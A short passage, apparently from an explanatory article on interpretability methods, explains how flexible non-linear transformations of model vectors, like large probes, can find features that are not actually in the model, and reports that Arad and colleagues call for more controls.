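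The new methods transform the vectors in more flexible, non-linear ways, which brings back an old problem with probes. Arad and colleagues cite research by Denis Sutter, Pimentel and others showing that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any feature, even one that is not in the model. They compare this to the way probes can memorise labels. The more flexible of the two new methods did no better than the simpler one on most tests, just as a large probe barely outscored a linear one in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more controls to check that a method has found a feature in the model rather than learned it itself.
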